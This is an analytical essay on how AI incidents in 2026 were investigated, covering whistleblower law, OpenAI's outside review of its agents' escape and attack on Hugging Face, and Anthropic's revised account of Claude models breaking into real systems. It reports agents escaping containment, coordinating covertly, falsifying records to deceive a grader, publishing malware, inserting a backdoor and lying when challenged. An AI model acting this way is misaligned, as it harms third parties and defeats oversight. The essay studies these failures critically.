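If ten employees know, the same fear lowers the chance from 99.9% to about 40%. Fear therefore does most damage when few people know the secret, which tends to be the case with senior managers' decisions. The real effect could be worse than calculated, because one well-publicised dismissal can frighten everybody at once.

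Fear also biases testimony in managers' favor, because it deters employees from criticizing them but not from praising them. Interviewing more people won't correct that bias if they all have the same reason for caution. Emails and logs can help, but frightened employees also put less in writing.

Altman was chief executive again while WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed his staff. Hundreds of employees had signed a letter demanding his return, and anyone who told the investigators he was dishonest was criticising the person who ran the company. Farrow thought many people who had voiced urgent concerns changed their position once they saw Altman would win. This doesn't show what anyone told WilmerHale, but staff had every incentive to hold back. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline on the same day it announced the review was over.

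The 2026 dismissals could affect outside evaluators in a similar way. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before the three researchers lost their jobs, so the dismissals themselves cannot have made its witnesses more guarded. But the next employee assigned to help an evaluator may send every answer through a lawyer or answer only the exact question asked, and the evaluator may never notice what was left out.

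Fear can keep witnesses silent, but it can also lead them to blame a colleague falsely to save their own jobs. Dismissed employees have a reason to describe a legitimate dismissal as retaliation. Investigators need protected witnesses, but they still have to check what those witnesses say.

### What California law protects

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so its employees there can rely on two state laws. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, and is protected even if making such reports is part of their job.

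SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, adds protection for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Since January 2026 they have been able to report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The statute defines such a risk partly by scale, for example the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

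Under both laws, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of the violations, and calling its investigation thorough would not be enough. It also could not normally rely on privileged findings while withholding them.

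The protections still leave large gaps for someone in Korbak's position. Neither law lists journalists or private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. Section 1102.5 also allows employers to act against employees who disclose trade secrets or breach attorney-client privilege, and an AI developer may regard much of what its safety staff know as a trade secret. If the three researchers had told a manager that OpenAI was violating SB 53, that report could have been protected even if their exchanges with METR were not. Their public statements do not establish whether they made such a report.

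It is also unclear whether the laws protect an employee who speaks only to an outside law firm commissioned to investigate. They protect reports to superiors and authorised colleagues but do not expressly mention such firms, so she would probably have to argue that the firm was acting for the managers who hired it. She would be safer also reporting the same facts in writing to a superior or the attorney general.

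SB 53 met part of a demand that AI workers had made in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against workers who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, they objected that ordinary whistleblower laws concern illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. About half of the signatories withheld their names. California now protects some warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct, but not the public disclosures that the signatories wanted protected.

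When Farrow discussed the subject in April 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI employees who disclose safety concerns. He suggested copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. But even a strong statute works mainly by letting employees sue after they are dismissed. A witness deciding what to tell an investigator has to weigh that distant remedy against the immediate loss of her job.

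## OpenAI and Hugging Face: outside researchers on the company's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran its own investigation and also let three outside researchers examine the incident. The researchers published a 91-page report, so anyone can read their findings and methods, which nobody can do with WilmerHale's review of Altman. But OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, supplied their data and could remove material from their report.

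### From a cybersecurity test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and some began leaving messages there. From 8 July they exploited flaws in that service to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

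Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, while following up an alert about its own systems, and disclosed its role a day later.

Hugging Face found the attack first and had its own logs, which gave the public a source that OpenAI did not control. It published a technical account in late July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found this account more technical than the report OpenAI released a month later, because it included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. But Hugging Face could see only what reached its own servers, while OpenAI held the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the record of how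 they got out.

### Seven questions and two days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the work.

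The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free credits for OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software call its models, and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. The credits paid for analysing the evidence, so they were closer to a research budget than to income. But the investigators could not have done the work in that time without the credits.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was fair, but the answer put some of the responsibility on the test's design, since ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the test's target programs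 were impossible to break into as instructed.

METR had earlier proposed also investigating how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement left out all three questions. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

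OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and the end date because the attack on Hugging Face had effectively ended by then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. The dates are defensible for an inquiry into that attack alone, but they leave out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in those systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

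The later intrusion also involved another internal model from the same family as Astra, and OpenAI was preparing to release that other model. OpenAI had said on 28 July that no model planned for release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its technical report is consistent with that statement, and describes the other model as distinct from Astra, with different later training. But the period the investigators examined did not include the other model's involvement, which was the part of the episode closest to a future product.

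The choice of questions probably mattered more than the choice of dates. On 27 June, well inside the permitted period, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. They decided they did not need to stop the test, and eleven days later the agents were online. The investigators could not assess the decision to let the test continue, because all seven questions concerned the models and the test, not the staff.

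### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. It handed over the full contents of the main message board only late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data, saying the complete data would take much longer to assemble.

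During the second visit they found a way to measure the gaps in the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Of 100 messages they drew at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched again and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and traced 25%. It had picked the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that these transcripts contained about 30% of the agent activity.

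OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They traced six more to the agent, or to an automated script it had probably written, but not to the exact action, and they could not trace the remaining one.

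A sample of 100 is enough to rule out a large gap. Suppose missing agents had written 5% of the messages. The chance of drawing one or none of their messages would be:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 4%

The investigators said their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, a slightly stronger claim than this sample alone can support. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The test could not detect agents that never used the board, although other searches suggested that little of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

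The extra data changed the findings. The three investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records. They also discovered that what they had thought was the name of a phase of the agents' project was the name of an individual agent, which had coordinated much of the work. They would have published a less accurate account if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

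The outside researchers' right to describe gaps in the evidence may have helped them get more of it. Once both sides knew that the evidence covered about 30% of the activity, OpenAI had to either supply the rest or release a report that included this limitation. OpenAI also deserves credit for checking the unflattering estimate with a larger sample and confirming it.

The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's word for some facts. They saw one transcript from between 26 June and 6 July, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps. Yet OpenAI's own report describes agents gaining lasting control of the shared service during those days and exchanging credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service before the attack, which may be why it did not count these steps as critical, but an outsider might have disagreed.

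### Agents that already had the answers

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

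The investigators' most useful finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they got each flag. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and journalists repeated this explanation, including Fortune (2026) in late July. But the transcripts showed that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of finding one another, more than two days before the attack.

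In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were guarding against, so they could have just submitted the flags.

The difference affects the remedy. Hiding test answers more carefully would help against agents trying to find the answers, but not against agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the grader.

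OpenAI adopted the correction unevenly in two documents it released on the same day as the investigators' report. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary, stated that most agents already had the correct flag, but OpenAI's technical report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

OpenAI's data did strengthen the answer to the seventh question. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of the company's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents with large reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board, so impossible tasks and OpenAI's decision to let agents keep trying both appear to have contributed.

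### Records the agents had falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had altered entries so that the recorded action or result was false. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

The investigators looked for more ambitious falsification and found none. They argued that if agents had managed to erase evidence of their own tampering, there should also have been partial successes along the way, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because better falsification is harder to find. Agents also gained further control of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts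 from that week to check.

OpenAI gave a different account in its technical report, acknowledging attempts at tampering but saying that none it observed had affected the logs its "graders or monitors ultimately see". The two accounts could both be true if graders and monitors did not use the transcripts the investigators received. However, Wijk and colleagues guessed that a grader would have relied on transcripts like the ones they received, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. OpenAI had seen their drafts while preparing its report, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not raise the discrepancy.

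### Reading the evidence with a model that took part

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. Axios reported that Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the result a "slop-vestigation".

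Some errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Other errors were biased towards the agents under investigation. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analysis agent to review this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

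Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They saw no specific case of it but were not confident they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When an analysis agent traces a message to its author, a person can check the transcript. A finding that something hardly ever happened is much harder to verify, because a person would have to read everything the analysis agent passed over. The report's most reassuring finding, that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, is of this kind, and it came from an analyst with a known tendency to be charitable. An early search for deception had already missed the falsified records. The report's criticisms are therefore more credible than its reassurances, as they would be in a report by a lenient law firm.

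A second model that had no part in the incident could have provided a check. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face used open-source models for its forensic work on the attack.

The investigators also could not run the main model, so they could not test their explanations by experiment. For instance, they could not find out whether its agents would have stopped if their instructions had allowed them to report a task as impossible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it left the investigators with only the record of one episode. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator might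 still be able to run it.

### What only OpenAI could explain

OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers much of what the outsiders could not examine, including the warnings. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, a week after the alert of 27 June, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI then found evidence that agents had taken control of it, paused some tests, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

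OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. But its on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier. OpenAI did not explain why the information failed to reach those leaders, but said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outside investigators would normally have interviewed the people concerned, whereas METR and Redwood interviewed nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and the data.

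OpenAI reported that some agents had earned rewards during training after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, which can make such behaviour more common. In one example, an agent received credit for copying the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI published charts showing that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This admission is fairly credible because it goes against OpenAI's own interest. But readers cannot tell from the charts how OpenAI chose the run or the period, and the outside investigators had no authority to check.

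The claims that favour OpenAI need more caution. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also wrote that it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitors it ran over past records. If the current system benefited from the same improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

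OpenAI also hired the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but did not specify which ones. CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that improves a company's chances of keeping the underlying analysis privileged. The public therefore knows CrowdStrike's conclusions about the security failures only through OpenAI, whereas it has METR and Redwood's full account of the agents' behaviour.

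### Five weeks of disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote in a statement it called preliminary that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July or what its staff had seen in May. A week later it disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and described the main model as a prototype it never intended to release. In early August its staff told the Black Hat security conference about the earlier message boards and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The 27 June decision appeared in the technical report of 26 August.

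Most of the important additions showed that the incident was larger or had begun earlier than first reported. Some of this is normal, because a company that waits until it understands everything will warn people too late. OpenAI also dated its updates so that readers could follow them. But at least one OpenAI team had known about the agents' unauthorised communication since May. It is unclear from the public statements whether the people who wrote the first announcement also knew.

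OpenAI also admitted more fault in the shorter summary of 26 August than in the technical report of the same date. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that they would fail if they used another approach. Wijk and colleagues did not publish the full instructions either.

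### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators were guaranteed the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, limited the published version to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and of the size of the agents' budgets.

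The agreement had one valuable safeguard, which let the investigators state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They wrote that it had not. Readers of the redacted Cruise reports had no such statement. It is only as reliable as the investigators, but unlike the public, they had seen the missing material.

Beyond redaction, OpenAI also influenced the report by commenting on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Such comments can correct real mistakes, especially when outsiders have studied the systems for only six days, but readers cannot tell which changes corrected mistakes and which only softened the report.

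### Letters from Congress and the states

The first official demands came on 3 August, before either report, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, including material from its internal investigation and everything relating to the main model. They demanded protection for whistleblowers, two months before news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers who helped investigate the incident. They also asked OpenAI to stop running such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Their letter gave the early explanation that the agents were after an answer key, which shows that officials may repeat a company's first account.

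A week later, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). They asked the company to release its logs and called for a full congressional investigation. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its own publications, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the maker of the shared software service.

Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas, called the reply insufficient. He wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as public release. He objected to the narrow date range and listed open questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether agents had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. METR and Redwood could not have settled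 these questions because the seven they worked from did not cover them.

Casar overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July, because OpenAI briefly paused some of them after the second alert. Meeting his demand for the logs would also be risky, since they contain working attack methods and other companies' private data, but giving them to a public body in confidence would avoid most of that risk. OpenAI cited the report in its defence, but Casar also drew much of his criticism from the investigators' findings and their list of limitations.

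The states do not need OpenAI's agreement to seek evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the last week of August, according to Axios. Privilege is unlikely to protect the transcripts, and a state could also question the staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

### Would tougher terms keep outsiders out?

Some readers objected to calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite its authors back. Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

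The published findings do not look like the work of people protecting a client. They contradict OpenAI's first account of the motive, describe falsified records that OpenAI played down, and list the investigation's weaknesses at length. The footnote gives more reason to worry about what may have been left out and about the tone, neither of which readers can check.

The argument about deterrence is strong while access is voluntary, because strict terms could lead more companies to refuse investigators. Suppose eight companies in ten would admit investigators on lenient terms, and the investigators would find half of what matters. On strict terms, two in ten would admit them, and they would find nine-tenths. The public would learn more than twice as much under the lenient terms. But this calculation treats all facts as equally important, and the company helps choose which facts investigators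 see. At OpenAI, the excluded material included the staff's decisions and the training that shaped the model. Companies with the most to hide may refuse even lenient terms.

The footnote also shows a problem with relying on invitations. Even honest investigators have a reason to soften what they write if they must protect their future access. Cotra told Axios that AI companies need rules "enforced uniformly and fairly", referring to standards to stop models from being motivated to cheat. A uniform duty to admit investigators would also mean that no company was at a disadvantage for opening its records while its rivals kept theirs closed. This is one reason people have called for a federal investigator.

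## Anthropic: a company revises its own explanation

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems. On 30 July it mainly blamed the way the tests had been set up, but six weeks later it withdrew that explanation and found fault with the models' behaviour too. Anthropic's own staff did the investigating and wrote both accounts.

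### A week from search to explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a quick review. Staff began it on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July they notified the three organisations affected. Neither of the two they reached had noticed a break-in.

As in OpenAI's test, the models had to retrieve a flag, here by breaking into a fictional company's machine. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environments. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

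Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

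Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they were offline and so had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often referred to the internet as a simulation.

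The same account already contained much of the evidence against Anthropic's interpretation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. It needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money for the phone number. Anthropic conceded that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped for that reason.

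Anthropic's diagnosis had begun to shift by 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as the operational failure. Anthropic also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact.

### Rerunning the record with altered evidence

The full retraction came on 9 September, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was the model's own statements. It now described the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

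An investigator who doubts an employee's innocent explanation can check it against emails and other people's accounts, but can't rerun the employee's decision. Researchers can come close to doing that with a model, using a method called resampling. They cut the transcript off just before a decision and let the model continue from there many times. Then they change one piece of evidence in the transcript, repeat the reruns and compare how often the model takes the harmful action. If a false belief caused the action, evidence against the belief should make the action rarer.

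Evidence that the internet was real did little to change how often Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

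Explicit evidence changed the model's behavior more than the weaker signs did. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. If the model had made an honest mistake, the weaker signs would have stopped it, and if it had been completely indifferent to harm, it would have continued despite the explicit line. Biased reasoning fits both results, because the model stopped only when it could no longer reinterpret the evidence.

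The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly done so in its reasoning during the run for only about 1%. Part of this gap exists because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model often ignored. But the original model called 72% of the outputs simulated in its reasoning, so a failure to comment does not explain the whole gap.

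Resampling also undercut the most hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic had drawn "cautious optimism" partly from the internal research model, the newest of the three, which stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought a new and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be:

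1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

Anthropic was unsure whether the model's chances to stop are independent of one another. If they are not, a model that fails to stop early might continue indefinitely. Either way, the original transcript recorded an unusually good outcome, which nobody could have known from reading it.

Some results suggested that the design of the tests contributed to the models' behaviour. The internal model always gave up soon after losing its target if its instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

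The method has weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, and language models graded most of the results. The reruns also started from a record that already contained misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Only people with access to the model can repeat the work. OpenAI's outside investigators had no access to the main model in their case, whereas Anthropic said in July that the review it was discussing with METR would include such access.

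Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. In August it had suggested that flawed training tasks, which models could pass by cheating, were partly to blame for the incidents. In September it reported that biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. This counts against the idea that the tasks directly rewarded biased reasoning, though they could still have encouraged recklessness.

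The break-ins themselves have a clearer cause. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. In July it attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but did not say whose job it had been to check. The September assessment was mainly about the models. Resampling can explain a model's decision, but investigators would need interviews and emails to find out why the two companies misunderstood each other.

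### The transcripts that the first search missed

For the July account, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The AI agents that did the search missed transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest incident in the July account.

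METR had therefore improved the investigation before starting work. A company searching for its own purposes can settle for a sample that looks large enough, but handing the evidence to outsiders makes the company ask whether the evidence is complete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", wording that does not rule out less severe ones.

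Finding all four again is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a scan that caught only 70% of serious incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 24%). The four were also a favourable sample, because earlier searches had already found them. And Claude was reading transcripts produced by Claude. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

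### Why the first account was too kind

As with OpenAI's disclosures, most of the important corrections made Anthropic look worse. The company raised its count of incidents and moved the date of the first one back to January. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

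The higher count is a normal result of a wider search, but the change of interpretation is harder to excuse. Anthropic ended its July account with four contrasts between its own case and OpenAI's. Two of them still stand. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own records, and its models used an open connection, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. The September findings badly weakened the other two, which were that the failure was mainly operational and that the newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. This did not require dishonesty from anyone at Anthropic. People writing quickly about their own product chose the more comfortable of two available interpretations.

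The retraction is good evidence of candour. Anthropic named the claim it was withdrawing, explained the error and released the 1,022-page transcript of the most worrying run. Few outsiders could have forced the correction, because Anthropic held the transcripts and the models. But Anthropic already expected METR to see them, which gave it a practical reason to correct itself first. It is impossible to tell how much of the candour came from that.

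Speed still mattered in July because the affected organisations needed to know at once. Anthropic could have published the same facts on the same day and left open what the models had believed. First reports from AI developers deserve more trust on what happened than on why, though even the facts in them are likely to be incomplete.

Outsiders could check a few of those facts. An online researcher identified the malicious package as mlflow-ui, and the journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, looked it up in public records, which showed 19 downloads on 18 July and a quarantine within 18 minutes of publication. Anthropic had reported that 15 systems were affected and that the package was online for roughly an hour. The download figure is compatible with Anthropic's count, since one computer can download a package twice, and the shorter time online would, if anything, help Anthropic.

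Who stopped the package is less clear. Anthropic wrote in July that PyPI's security systems had removed it automatically, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the malware and warning of it. Both accounts could be true if his warning triggered an automatic quarantine. Public records like these cannot show what a model's reasoning contained or what Anthropic's staff knew.

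### A test with internet access on purpose

Another incident cast more doubt on the July explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test in July. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor, or hidden means of access, into a real software project. When challenged, it used a false account to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's recorded history. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted.

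The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

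Both organisations therefore found fault with the model, and neither could blame an accidental connection. The institute was examining its own test, so it had a reason to blame the model. Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, which makes its harsh verdict the more persuasive of the two.

The institute's replays also limit what Anthropic's September experiments can prove. In the PyPI case, an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package as planned. In the institute's scenario, a plain statement that the target was real had no such effect. The tasks differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but the mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't be a general explanation of why this model attacked real targets.

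Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved better, but in both cases some of the improvement could come from models recognising a test, so it might not carry over to real systems. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the institute's replays, newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

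### What METR could see and what it could publish

Before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, METR had shown that it would criticise the company in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey Anthropic had relied on. METR had also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot study early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

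The terms of METR's later work at Anthropic varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication check. But readers could see that reassurance only in a review that Anthropic had allowed to be published. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal risk report.

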